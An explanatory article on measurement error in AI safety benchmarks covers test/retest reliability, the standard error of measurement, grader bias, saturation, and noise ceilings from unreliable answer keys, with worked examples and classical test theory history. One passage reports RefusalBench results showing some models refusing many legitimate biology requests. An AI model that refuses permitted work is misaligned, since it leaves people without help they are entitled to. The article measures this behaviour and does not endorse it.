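# Test/retest reliability and the noise ceiling of AI safety benchmarks

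## What does it mean for a safety score to lie within its benchmark's noise?

A safety score lies within its benchmark's noise when measurement error alone could account for it. An AI safety benchmark is a standard set of prompts that testers give an AI system to find out how often it responds in a harmful way. The score is usually a violation rate, the share of the system's answers that count as unsafe. This rate contains measurement error. The same system can score slightly differently on two days, and some of the answers counted as unsafe may have been scored wrongly. Test theory, which psychologists first developed for exams and questionnaires, is a body of work on how to reason about such errors.

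Suppose a chatbot gives 10 unsafe answers to 500 harmful prompts, a violation rate of 2%. The next day, the testers run the same benchmark on the same chatbot and count 13 unsafe answers, or 2.6%. A reviewer then reads the 10 failures from the first day and finds that four were good answers. The difference between the two days is only three answers, which is too small to conclude that the chatbot got worse overnight. The review alone doesn't justify correcting the 2% to 1.2% either, because nobody has read the 490 answers that passed, and some of those may be unsafe. The remaining failures could also be noise, which would make the chatbot as good as perfect, but nothing in these figures supports that yet.

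### From a prompt to a score

AILuminate is a safety benchmark that the industry association MLCommons developed for testing general-purpose chatbots. The prompts in version 1.0 cover 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). A prompt might ask how to make a bomb, for example. A program sends it to the chatbot, then passes the prompt and the answer to a grader, which decides whether the answer violates a written standard. A grader can be a person, a simple program or a language model (also called a judge). AILuminate uses several language models and combines their verdicts. The score is the percentage of answers that the grader counts as violations.

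In a mathematics test, the grader would compare the answer with an answer key. The bomb prompt has no single correct reply, so its grader is based on human labels instead. MLCommons hired two companies to label sample answers as violating or not. Three raters judged each answer, the majority decided the label, and MLCommons used the labels to train models for the grader. Other benchmarks store a label or reference answer for every item. An item is one prompt or question, together with whatever is needed to score the answer.

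Each of these steps could have come out differently. Another team writing about the same hazards would have produced different prompts, some of them harder for this chatbot. Rerunning the benchmark keeps the prompts fixed, so it cannot measure how much the choice of prompts affected the score.

The chatbot can answer the same prompt differently because most language models pick their words partly by chance. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes an experiment that sent models identical prompts many times with the settings held constant. Some prompts produced an unsafe answer only some of the time, although for several models a large majority of prompts never produced one. In the case of the 500 prompts, the totals alone don't show whether the same prompts failed on both days. The 13 failures on the second day might include all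 10 from the first, which would suggest a fixed set of weak spots, or none of them, which would suggest a small risk spread over many prompts.

The grader can also change its verdict on an unchanged answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when language models gave a single verdict per question, at a setting that allowed considerable randomness, an average of 13.6% of verdicts flipped on repetition. At that rate, regrading alone would change 13 or 14 outcomes on a 100-question benchmark. The figure may not apply to safety tests, because 28% of the questions in that dataset had high flip rates, and a judge would presumably be much more consistent when grading a flat refusal to discuss bombs than when comparing two answers of similar quality.

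Finally, three other raters might have produced different human labels, particularly where the first three split two to one. Ghosh and colleagues considered the grader's mistakes a larger source of uncertainty for AILuminate than either the choice of prompts or the variation in answers.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, illustrates random and systematic error with two thermometers. Random error makes the first thermometer's readings fluctuate, while systematic error makes the second always read two degrees too high. Averaging a hundred readings from each would largely cancel the first thermometer's fluctuations, but the second's average would still be two degrees too high.

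Safety benchmarks have both random and systematic error. If a chatbot happens to word an answer carelessly one day and not the next, that is random error, and more runs will average it out. A grader that is too strict causes systematic error. MLCommons built its grader to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it marks many safe answers as unsafe as a result. The reported violation rate is therefore probably too high, and rerunning the benchmark would make the rate more stable without correcting it.

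The term "true score" in test theory is a little misleading. A system's true score is the average it would get over endless repetitions of the same measurement procedure. That average is free of random error, but it can still be wrong if the procedure itself is biased, for example by an overly strict grader.

Which errors count as random also depends on what the testers allow to vary. If they keep one judge model and one wording of its instructions, any harshness in that combination affects every run alike, but if they change both each time, it shows up as scatter between runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that conventional error bars leave this variation out. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included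 it. Collecting more answers can make the problem worse, because the conventional error bars shrink but the error from the judge does not, so the intervals narrow around a value that may be wrong.

### A stable score can measure the wrong thing

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when applied twice to the same thing, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab treats reliability as a precondition of validity, since we can't learn much about a system from a score that changes at random with every run. But a reliable test isn't necessarily valid. For example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is consistent but wrong.

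A model's refusal rate, for example, may well be highly repeatable. But *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompts about biological research, shows that ranking models by how often they refuse gives a misleading picture of their safety. Kimi K2.6 refused most often of the models compared, yet it scored close to zero on Youden's J, which here is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of legitimate requests it refuses. A model that refused every request would also score zero. Grok 4.20 scored higher on this measure than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often. Rerunning the benchmark would not have revealed this problem, because the refusal rate counts refusals of dangerous and legitimate requests alike.

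AILuminate has a similar limit. It sends single prompts, and its makers warn that an expert who adapted the attack to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. A more precise score would still cover only single prompts from less determined users.

Validity also affects what counts as a grading mistake. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the testing report published with the model, Anthropic describes a borderline case in which the model refused to name a dose for a drug injection and then explained how to inject more safely. The company says that its grading is "deliberately conservative" and that it flagged many responses for procedural detail even though they actively discouraged drug use. These verdicts are errors if the goal is to measure whether the model promotes drug use, but not if the goal is to measure whether it ever gives out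 such details. The reviewer in the case of the 500 prompts has to settle the same question before calling four failures misgraded.

### Blurred differences and capped scores

People use the phrase "within the noise" for two situations that call for different evidence. In the first, two scores may differ by chance alone, whether they come from the same chatbot, like the 2% and 2.6%, or from two rival chatbots. Chance can make a system look better or worse than it is. Repeated runs reduce this error, and its typical size is called the standard error of measurement in test theory.

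The other situation concerns the best score that any system could get. If a chatbot never gives an unsafe answer, but the grader wrongly flags one safe answer in every hundred, the chatbot will have about five failures on average over 500 prompts, a violation rate of 1%. This rate is the benchmark's noise floor, the error rate that a perfect system would still show because of scoring mistakes. When the mistakes are in an answer key, the more common term is noise ceiling, the best result that a perfect system could be expected to get. If the key is wrong on 15 of 500 questions, a system that answers every question correctly will score 97%, and it could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

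Such mistakes are ordinary. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) quotes a school mathematics problem that begins "You had 14 bags" and asks how many bags there are, yet the stored answer is 2. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong labels to several recurring causes. The most common is a construction rule that rewards an answer for meeting some formal requirement when another answer is better. Newer datasets also inherit wrong labels from older ones, and some questions have no single best answer.

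A faulty grader can distort a score as much as a faulty answer key. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the automatic grader awarded no credit, although this equals the reference solution, √6P/18. In the three benchmarks built from public exercises, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to the benchmark or its grader and only four to the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol's score on one of these three, PHYBench, rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after the team removed 13 of the 100 questions and changed the grading.

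These are tests of ability, and a safety benchmark may have a quite different share of scoring errors. The audit of those three benchmarks also covered only questions on which the graders had failed every one of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts, so it could find correct answers marked wrong but not wrong answers marked correct. The reviewer who reads 10 failures and skips 490 passes also misses any credit wrongly given.

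When a model scores well on a benchmark, its last few failures may still be real. Vendrow and colleagues examined fifteen older benchmarks, mostly of language and mathematics, on which many researchers had assumed that the remaining failures were the benchmark's fault. On most of the fifteen, faulty labels or questions did account for more than half of the models' failures. But after the team cleaned up the questions, even the best models of January 2025 still made real errors on most of the tasks. For example, several could not say whether a pen or a cup of coffee "got full of ink".

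If the chatbot's 2% equaled the noise floor of its benchmark, a perfect system might have scored the same. A system with a few real failures might also have scored 2%, if the grader had marked fewer safe answers as unsafe this time or missed some unsafe ones. The benchmark would be too noisy to distinguish the two systems.

### Why the problem grows near the maximum

A grading error that wrongly adds one percentage point to the failure rate matters little when a system fails on 30% of prompts, but it can double the reported rate when the system fails on 1%. Random error also becomes a bigger problem as failures become rare, because the scatter in the score shrinks more slowly than the differences of interest. On a test of 500 prompts, halving a violation rate of 20% removes 50 failures, which is hard to miss. Halving a rate of 2% removes five, not much more than the three-answer difference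 between the chatbot's own runs.

Stanford AIMS Lab explains this using an item's information, which is how much the item helps to place a system on a scale of ability. In the simplest model of test-taking, an item that a system passes with probability P contributes P × (1 − P). An item it passes half the time contributes 0.25, and one it passes 98% of the time contributes about 0.02. If a system is certain to pass every item, the total is zero and the test can't place it, even if the test separates weaker systems very well.

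This state is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Solaiman and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with the share rising with age. Some current safety scores are also too close to tell apart. On harmful requests in seven languages, Anthropic reports harmless responses from Claude Fable 5.1 in 99.53% of cases (±0.08) on its consumer website, against 99.54% (±0.07) for the earlier Fable 5. That difference is smaller than the margins, so it isn't evidence that either model is safer on this test. Without the website's standing instructions to the model, the figures were 94.67% (±0.73) and 96.94% (±0.21), a gap larger than the margins can explain. Scores from older system cards are harder to compare, because Anthropic updates its evaluations, which changes the results for earlier models.

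Scoring errors matter most for targets at the top of the scale. AILuminate reserves its grade "Excellent" for systems with at most 0.1% violating answers. Its lower grades compare a system with a reference drawn from two smaller open models. The same strict grader scores both, so much of its bias cancels out. The threshold for "Excellent" is absolute, so the bias does not cancel out there.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

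## How does repeat testing set the smallest error that can be claimed?

Repeat testing shows how much a score varies when the system has not changed. Testers can claim a difference between two scores only if it is clearly larger than that variation. The method for calculating how much larger it must be comes from classical test theory, which the British psychologist Charles Spearman founded with a 1904 paper. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, traces the theory's basic statements to that paper: an observed score consists of a true score and an error, and parallel tests can reveal how large the errors are.

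Spearman was studying intelligence, and measurement error was making related things look less related than they are. The statistician Karl Pearson had found a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers for both mental and physical traits. Spearman corrected the mental ability figure for measurement error and got 0.8. *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* (Traub, 1997) recounts that Pearson called Spearman's correction formula "clearly wrong" because it could produce correlations above 1, and asked for a proof. Spearman published one in 1907. In 1910, he and the psychologist William Brown each gave a version which stressed that the errors in different measurements must be independent.

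### A score as truth plus error

The central equation of the theory is

X = T + E

where X is the score a system gets on one run of a benchmark, T is its true score and E is the error on that run. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with students who want to keep their age private. Each student flips a coin before answering, then adds a year to their real age for heads or subtracts one for tails. T is the real age, and E is one year in either direction. Spearman wrote in 1904 that over a long series such errors "always more and more perfectly counterbalance one another".

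Some of the theory's assumptions hold by definition. The true score is the average over endless repetitions, so the errors must average zero. *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (Lord and Novick, 1968), the standard treatment of the theory, also defines the true score so that errors are uncorrelated with it.

The assumption that errors are independent can fail. Brown doubted that errors were random and later published data that he thought proved they were not. According to Traub, Spearman replied that if errors did turn out to be linked, as when a person is ill while taking both tests, the investigator should design a better experiment. Similarly, if testers run a benchmark twice in an hour while a server fault cuts off long answers, both scores contain the same error, so their agreement is not evidence of precision.

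Now suppose that testers run a benchmark on many systems. Part of the spread in the scores comes from real differences between the systems and part from error. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, which is the standard deviation (SD) squared. Because true scores and errors are uncorrelated, their variances simply add up:

var(X) = var(T) + var(E)

The reliability coefficient is the share of the total that is real:

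reliability = var(T) / var(X)

A reliability coefficient of 0.90 means that real differences between the systems account for 90% of the variance in their scores. Testers can't calculate this share directly because nobody can observe true scores, so Spearman estimated it by measuring everything twice.

Two measurements are parallel if every system has the same true score on both and the errors have the same variance on both. The scores are then X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂, where T is the true score and E₁ and E₂ are the errors. The covariance of the two scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is var(T) plus the covariances of T with E₁, T with E₂, and E₁ with E₂. Under the assumptions, those three covariances are zero, so the covariance of the scores is var(T). A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two SDs. Both measurements have the same SD, so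 that product is var(X), and the correlation is var(T) / var(X), which is the reliability.

The same algebra produces the correction that annoyed Pearson. The observed correlation between two measures equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two tests have reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, perfectly correlated traits would show a correlation of only 0.72. Spearman divided the observed correlation by that square root to estimate the true one. The result can exceed 1 if a reliability estimate is too low.

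Two runs are not enough to show whether they were parallel. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* points out that testers need at least four tests to check such assumptions against the data. The assumption is easier to accept when testers rerun an identical procedure than when they write a second exam, because nothing has changed that would obviously shift the true scores.

### Choosing what counts as error

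What counts as error depends on what the testers allow to vary between repetitions. Lee and Harris (2025) write in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that there is "no universally correct or optimal definition of replications". The usual ways of estimating reliability differ in how they define a repetition, often without the testers noticing.

To estimate test/retest reliability, testers give the same test on two occasions and correlate the scores. Anything that changed in between counts as error. For a chatbot, this includes randomness in its answers, any changes in the grader's verdicts and any update to the model. The prompts stay the same, so the luck of choosing them counts as part of the true score rather than as error.

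Early test theorists distrusted reliability estimates from repeat testing. Truman Kelley argued in 1923 that people remember their earlier answers, and G. Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson added in 1937 that this memory makes the estimate too high. A chatbot that starts every run afresh doesn't remember its earlier answers, but it can have a fixed weakness on certain prompts and fail them both times, which similarly raises the correlation.

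Split-half reliability needs only one run. The testers divide the items at random into two halves, score each half separately and correlate the results. The two halves contain different prompts, so here the choice of prompts counts as error. Anything that affected the whole run equally, such as a grader that was unusually strict that day, isn't counted as error because it affected both halves in the same way.

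The split-half result also depends on the split, and even a test of ten items allows 126 of them. Cronbach's alpha, which Lee Cronbach named in 1951, amounts to an average over all the splits. For a test of n items, it is

alpha = n / (n − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

If scores on the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the total scores would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be zero. If systems that fail one item also tend to fail others, the total scores spread out further and alpha rises. Like the split-half method, alpha counts variation from the choice of items as error but ignores variation between occasions. Lee and Harris warn that investigators who want to know how candidates would rank on other questions on another day will probably overstate the reliability if they report alpha from a single session.

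Internal consistency, which alpha estimates, can be much higher than the correlation between repeat tests. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* cites a study in which four mood questionnaires had an average internal consistency of 0.84, but when the same people answered again half an hour later, the average correlation was only 0.50. Both figures are correct, but a researcher can rely on the higher one only to measure someone's current mood, not to learn something lasting about the person. Separating several sources of error at once requires generalizability theory, an extension of the classical theory.

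### How length improves reliability

The correlation between two halves understates the reliability of the whole test, because each half is only half as long. Spearman and Brown published the remedy in adjacent articles in the same journal issue of 1910. If a test has reliability r, a test K times as long has the reliability

K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Adding the scores from K parallel tests multiplies every true score by K, so the variance of the true scores grows by a factor of K². The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their variance grows only by a factor of K. Real differences therefore make up a larger share of the total variance as K increases.

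If two halves of a test correlate at 0.80, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the full test a reliability of about 0.89. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 reaches 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200. Further gains require many more items, and a benchmark at 0.90 would need eleven times as many to reach 0.99. The formula assumes that the new items are as good as the old ones and have independent errors. A developer who pads a benchmark with reworded copies of its prompts gains less reliability than the formula predicts, because a chatbot that fails on one copy will often fail on the others.

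### From the coefficient to a margin in points

A reliability of 0.90 doesn't yet tell anyone whether a three-point lead is meaningful. For that, testers need the size of the error in points. Since var(E) is whatever remains of var(X) after subtracting var(T), it equals var(X) × (1 − reliability). Taking the square root gives the standard error of measurement:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Stanford AIMS Lab works through an example in which systems' scores on a benchmark have an SD of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The total variance is 25, of which 22.5 is real and 2.5 is error. The SEM is the square root of 2.5, or 1.58 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 SEMs, so a single score is uncertain by about 3.1 points in either direction.

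Comparing two systems is harder than pinning down one, because both scores contain error. If the errors are independent, their variances add even though the scores are subtracted: 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. The typical error in the difference is therefore √5, or 2.24 points, which is √2 times the SEM. Doubling the SEM would be too pessimistic, because the two errors sometimes point in the same direction and partly cancel. The smallest detectable difference is then

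1.96 × √2 × SEM

which comes to about 4.4 points in this example. If two systems have the same true score, random error alone will push their scores further apart than this in only 5% of comparisons.

The margin for the gap between two scores is √2 times the margin for one score, a factor that is easy to forget. Stanford AIMS Lab rounds 1.96 up to 2, obtains a margin of 3.2 points and warns that two models closer together than that may swap ranks when the test is repeated. The warning is correct, but 3.2 points is the margin for one score. Anyone who treated every gap above 3.2 points as real would be wrong in about 16% of comparisons between equally good systems, roughly three times as often as intended.

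Testers who have run the benchmark twice on several systems can calculate the smallest detectable difference without a reliability coefficient. They subtract each system's first score from its second and calculate the SD of these differences. This SD already includes the error of both runs, so they only need to multiply it by 1.96.

The word "detectable" is slightly misleading. If one system's true score is 4.4 points higher than another's, random error will push the observed gap below 4.4 about half the time, and the testers will miss the difference. The true difference would have to be about 6.3 points for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An observed gap of less than 4.4 points therefore does not show that two systems are equally safe.

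More runs reduce the margin, but slowly. Averaging four runs of each system halves the SEM to 0.79 points and the smallest detectable difference to 2.2 points. Halving both again takes sixteen runs per system.

### The same test can look reliable or unreliable

The reliability coefficient depends on the group tested as well as on the test. Suppose the systems in the example improve until they all score within a narrow range, and the SD falls from 5 points to 2. The benchmark, its grader and the SEM of 1.58 stay the same. The total variance is then 4, of which 2.5 is still error, so the reliability is 1 − 2.5/4, or 0.375. Each score is as precise as before, but reliability has fallen from 0.90 because the systems are now too similar for this benchmark to rank well.

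A test's reliability also rises when the people taking it differ more from one another. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* describes a hypothetical exam for first-year graduate students in psychometrics, who all know about the same amount. The exam's reliability is low until some undergraduates with no statistics and a few professional psychometricians take it as well. The coefficient then rises sharply, although the exam is no better at distinguishing the graduate students. In *Procedures in employment psychology*, a test with a reliability of 0.50 reaches 0.87 in a group whose scores are twice as spread out.

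A benchmark developer could produce a high coefficient, deliberately or not, by including a few old models with poor safety training. That coefficient would be almost no evidence of whether the benchmark can separate the best models, whose safety scores often lie close together.

Lee and Harris describe the SEM as relatively insensitive to the group tested, so it is the better figure to carry from one group to another. Calculating it from one group's reliability and another group's SD leads to serious mistakes. If testers combined the reliability of 0.90 from the varied group with the SD of 2 from the similar one, they would get an SEM of 0.63 and a smallest detectable difference of about 1.8 points, when the correct difference is still 4.4.

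### When the error depends on the score

On a benchmark where each answer either passes or fails, the SEM can't be quite the same for every system, although we have treated it that way so far. A chatbot that almost never fails has less room for its score to vary on a retest than one that fails half the prompts.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord dealt with this in the 1950s by treating each item as a draw from a very large pool, of which the test-taker can answer a certain proportion correctly. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses with a biased coin. Lee (2005), in *A Multinomial Error Model for Tests with Polytomous Items*, gives Lord's formula for the SEM of someone who answers y out of n items correctly:

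SEM = √(y × (n − y) / (n − 1))

Swapping passes and failures gives the same result, so y can also stand for the number of unsafe answers. On a benchmark of 500 prompts, the formula gives the following values. The last column assumes that the two systems have similar scores.

| Unsafe answers | Violation rate | SEM in answers | SEM in percentage points | Smallest detectable difference in percentage points |
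|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 3.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 10% | 6.7 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 20% | 9.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 250 | 50% | 11.2 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The difference between the chatbot's 10 unsafe answers on one day and 13 on the next is well within these margins. With counts that low, the results would have to differ by about nine answers for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The SEM is about a tenth of the score at a violation rate of 20%, but almost a third at 2%. Halving the rate from 20% to 10% is a drop of 50 answers, well above the roughly 22 needed to rule out chance. Halving it from 2% to 1% is a drop of only five answers, when between seven and eight are needed. The benchmark would need more than 1,100 prompts for an observed drop from 2% to 1% to rule out chance.

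A single SEM for a whole leaderboard is a kind of average over the systems, so it is too large for systems near 0% and too small for those near 50%.

At zero failures, Lord's formula gives an SEM of zero, as if the score were certain. The note *Standard Errors and Reliabilities* contrasts this with the Rasch model, which places test-takers on an open-ended scale of ability. There, a perfect score has an infinite standard error because it sets no upper limit on how able the test-taker might be. The infinite error is more sensible for safety, since a chatbot that gives an unsafe answer to one prompt in 500 on average would still complete a 500-prompt benchmark with no failures more than a third of the time. The normal distribution behind the factor of 1.96 is also a poor approximation when there are only a few failures.

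Lord's formula assumes, as Lee states explicitly, that the items are a random sample from a larger pool. The SEM of 3.1 answers therefore describes how much the count would vary with new prompts of the same kind. The count may vary less when the same 500 prompts are rerun. For example, if a chatbot always fails on the same ten prompts and never on any other, the count will be ten every time.

### What retesting misses

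Traub gives an early example of systematic error. In 1796, the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook for recording the passage of stars too late. Kinnebrook's timings had once agreed with Maskelyne's, but they differed by half a second by August 1795 and by almost a full second when he was dismissed. Repeating the observations on the same night would not have revealed the error, because Kinnebrook's timings would presumably have agreed with one another. Comparing observations made a year apart would have shown a change, but not whether the stars, the instrument or the observer had caused it.

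The second problem arises when a company updates a chatbot between two runs, because a real change then looks like measurement error. If some systems get safer and others less safe, the correlation between the runs falls and the benchmark appears less reliable than it is. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* cites a long-term study in which ability scores taken 66 years apart correlated at 0.66, although the short-term retest reliability was an estimated 0.90. Much of the difference was presumably real change in the people. But if every system gets worse by the same amount, the correlation stays the same, because it depends only on how the systems compare with one another. To avoid both effects, testers can fix the version of the model, run the repetitions close together and look at the average change as well as the correlation.

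Random error can also look like a real change. An unusually bad score is probably due partly to bad luck, which is unlikely to recur. With a reliability of 0.90, a system whose violation rate is 10 points above the group's average will average about 9 points above it on a retest. A developer who picks the worst result, patches the model and tests again should therefore expect a slightly better score even if the patch does nothing.

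Stable bias is harder to catch. If a grader adds one percentage point to every system's violation rate, the SD, the reliability and the SEM stay the same. Bias that affects some systems more than others can even raise reliability because, as Lee and Harris explain, such differences belong to the variance of the true scores. If the grader in the earlier example dislikes the writing style of certain chatbots, and this adds 4 to the variance between systems, the reliability rises from 0.90 to 0.91 even though the benchmark has become worse. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly warns that an alpha of 0.95 might mean that a benchmark reliably measures which models saw its questions during training.

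Pass/fail grading has a bias that Lord and Novick illustrated with the sexing of young chickens. Someone who misjudges a male chick can only call it female, so the errors for that chick all go in the same direction and never cancel out. Errors in grading any one answer as safe or unsafe also go in one direction, so repeating the test cannot average away a benchmark's noise floor.

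## How does an unreliable answer key cap measured accuracy?

An unreliable answer key caps measured accuracy because some of its labels are partly a matter of chance, which no system can predict. Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model can tell safe chatbot answers from unsafe ones, and its key has one human label for each of 500 answers. On a borderline answer, another rater might have chosen the other label, and so might the same rater on another day. Even a system with perfect judgment would disagree with some of these labels, and its expected score is the noise ceiling. The ceiling depends on how often raters would change their labels and how those changes are spread across the answers.

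### The ceiling for ratings

Some keys contain ratings instead of yes/no labels. For example, raters might score how harmful each answer is from 0 to 10, and testers might judge an automatic grader by how closely its scores correlate with the raters' scores. The equation X = T + E still applies, but to answers instead of systems. X is the rating an answer got, and T is the average rating it would get if the rating were repeated endlessly.

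A perfect grader would give every answer a score of T. Because the errors are uncorrelated with T, the covariance of T and X is var(T). Dividing it by the two SDs gives

correlation = var(T) / (SD(T) × SD(X)) = SD(T) / SD(X) = √reliability

Even a perfect grader can expect a correlation of only 0.80 with ratings whose reliability is 0.64. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives this limit for any prediction based on the item alone. Spearman's correction for attenuation (the weakening of correlations by measurement error) gives the same result if the true correlation is 1 and only the ratings contain error.

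The ceiling is lower if the grader's own scores are noisy. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares neural networks with people's judgments of whether images look authentic, calculates the ceiling as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.64 and the grader's scores 0.90, the ceiling falls from 0.80 to 0.76.

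The highest possible correlation with a set of ratings is the square root of their reliability. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers often mistake the reliability itself for this limit. Our ratings have a reliability of 0.64, so this mistake would make a grader that correlated with them at 0.64 look perfect. That grader would explain 0.64², or 41%, of the variance in the ratings, while a perfect grader would correlate at 0.8 and explain 64%.

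A low ceiling doesn't explain every low score. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model estimated how safe people would feel on the streets shown in images. The human ratings had a reliability of only 0.525, which limits the model's correlation with them to about 0.72, but the model reached 0.262. A single rating per image had a reliability of 0.138, which gives a ceiling of 0.37. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the ceiling to 0.90 would take about 27 ratings per image.

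The same arithmetic can show that noise doesn't explain a weak correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much adding irrelevant text to benchmark questions changed each model's success on each question. The changes were almost uncorrelated between models. Each estimate came from only 20 trials with the added text and 20 without, so noise might have hidden a correlation. But on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, noise would have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 to no less than 0.22, so the added text did affect different questions in different models.

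### The ceiling for yes/no labels

For yes/no labels, let p be the chance that a rater labels a particular answer unsafe. It is close to 1 for bomb instructions, close to 0 for a flat refusal and in between for a borderline answer. A system does best by always giving the more likely label, which matches one fresh label with probability max(p, 1 − p). The ceiling on measured accuracy is the average of this probability over all items.

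Retest agreement follows a different formula. Two independent labels for an item are both "unsafe" with probability p² and both "safe" with probability (1 − p)², so the expected agreement is the average of p² + (1 − p)² across items.

The ceiling is never lower than the agreement. Write m for the larger of p and 1 − p. Since 1 − m is at most m,

m² + (1 − m)² ≤ m × m + (1 − m) × m = m

The system and a second rater match a fresh label equally often only if m, the probability that a rater gives the more likely label, is 1 (raters always agree) or 0.5 (they split evenly). Between those values, the system matches more often because it always gives the more likely label, while a second rater sometimes gives the other one. If 90% of raters would call an answer unsafe, the system matches a fresh label 90% of the time, but two raters match each other only 82% of the time.

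Benchmarks with the same average retest agreement can have different accuracy ceilings. Suppose the average is 0.82. If every item has that agreement rate, the ceiling is 0.90. But suppose raters are certain about 64% of the items and choose randomly between two labels on the other 36%. They then agree with each other on all of the first group and half of the second, which also averages 0.82. The best system matches the key at the same rate, so the ceiling is 0.82.

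These two cases are the extremes, and any other spread of the noise puts the ceiling between them. The lower limit is the agreement itself. The upper limit, for equally noisy items, is

(1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

The following values are for a key with one label per item.

| Retest agreement | Ceiling if all the noise is in coin-toss items | Ceiling if every item is equally noisy | Expected errors of the best system on 500 items |
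|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 92 to 150 |
| 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 50 to 90 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 26 to 50 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 13 to 25 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 5 to 10 |

The two derivations are consistent. Suppose half of the items have a p of 0.9 and half have a p of 0.1, so that all are equally noisy. Labels coded as 1 and 0 then have a reliability of 0.64, and the best system's verdicts correlate with them at 0.80, the square root of 0.64.

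Using more raters per item can raise the ceiling, but only if raters are more likely to give one label than the other. If three raters vote independently on each item and each has a 90% chance of giving the more likely label, the majority gives it 97% of the time, which raises the ceiling from 0.90 to 0.97. More raters don't help on items where each rater is equally likely to give either label, because the majority is then equally likely to give either label too.

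Testers can locate the noise in an answer key by grouping items according to how many raters agreed. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for 500 chest X-rays in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*. Five radiologists had labelled each image for 12 findings, and the majority label became the key. Where all five agreed, three other radiologists matched the key 95% of the time on average. Where only three of the five agreed, they matched it 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from a coin flip.

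Items with disputed labels can make a weak system look as good as an expert. Elangovan and colleagues scored radiologists and AI models by F1, which combines the share of a system's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. When the task was to spot medical devices in images, the radiologists' F1 was 0.98 on images where annotators agreed unanimously, and two of the models scored more than 0.22 lower. On the most disputed images, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models scored slightly higher, at about 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%.

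### Is agreement between raters the ceiling?

Researchers in language processing have often treated agreement between raters (inter-annotator agreement) as the ceiling. *Text mining brain imaging reports* calls it "an upper bound for system performance", on the grounds that nobody would expect an automatic method to outperform people. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* offers the milder hypothesis that agreement approximates the upper bound.

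By the derivation above, the ceiling equals the agreement rate between raters only if all the noise is in coin-toss items. Otherwise it is higher. A system that scores at the agreement rate matches the key as often as another rater would, but it may still have room to improve.

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that agreement between annotators limits how well a system can score. They quote the claim from six papers, some by prominent researchers, but neither they nor a professional literature search service could find a source that establishes it. The search did find six papers with 20 systems that scored above this agreement. The median agreement for these systems was 0.75, and their median score was 0.84.

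These counterexamples are less conclusive than they look. They were found by searching for systems that beat the agreement, and the median score of the other systems Boguslav and Cohen analysed was about 17 points below it. Most of the papers also measured the systems by F1, while agreement is often a kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and can therefore be much lower. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 results aren't just noise because scores and agreement were strongly correlated, but picking only systems that score above the agreement would produce a positive correlation by itself.

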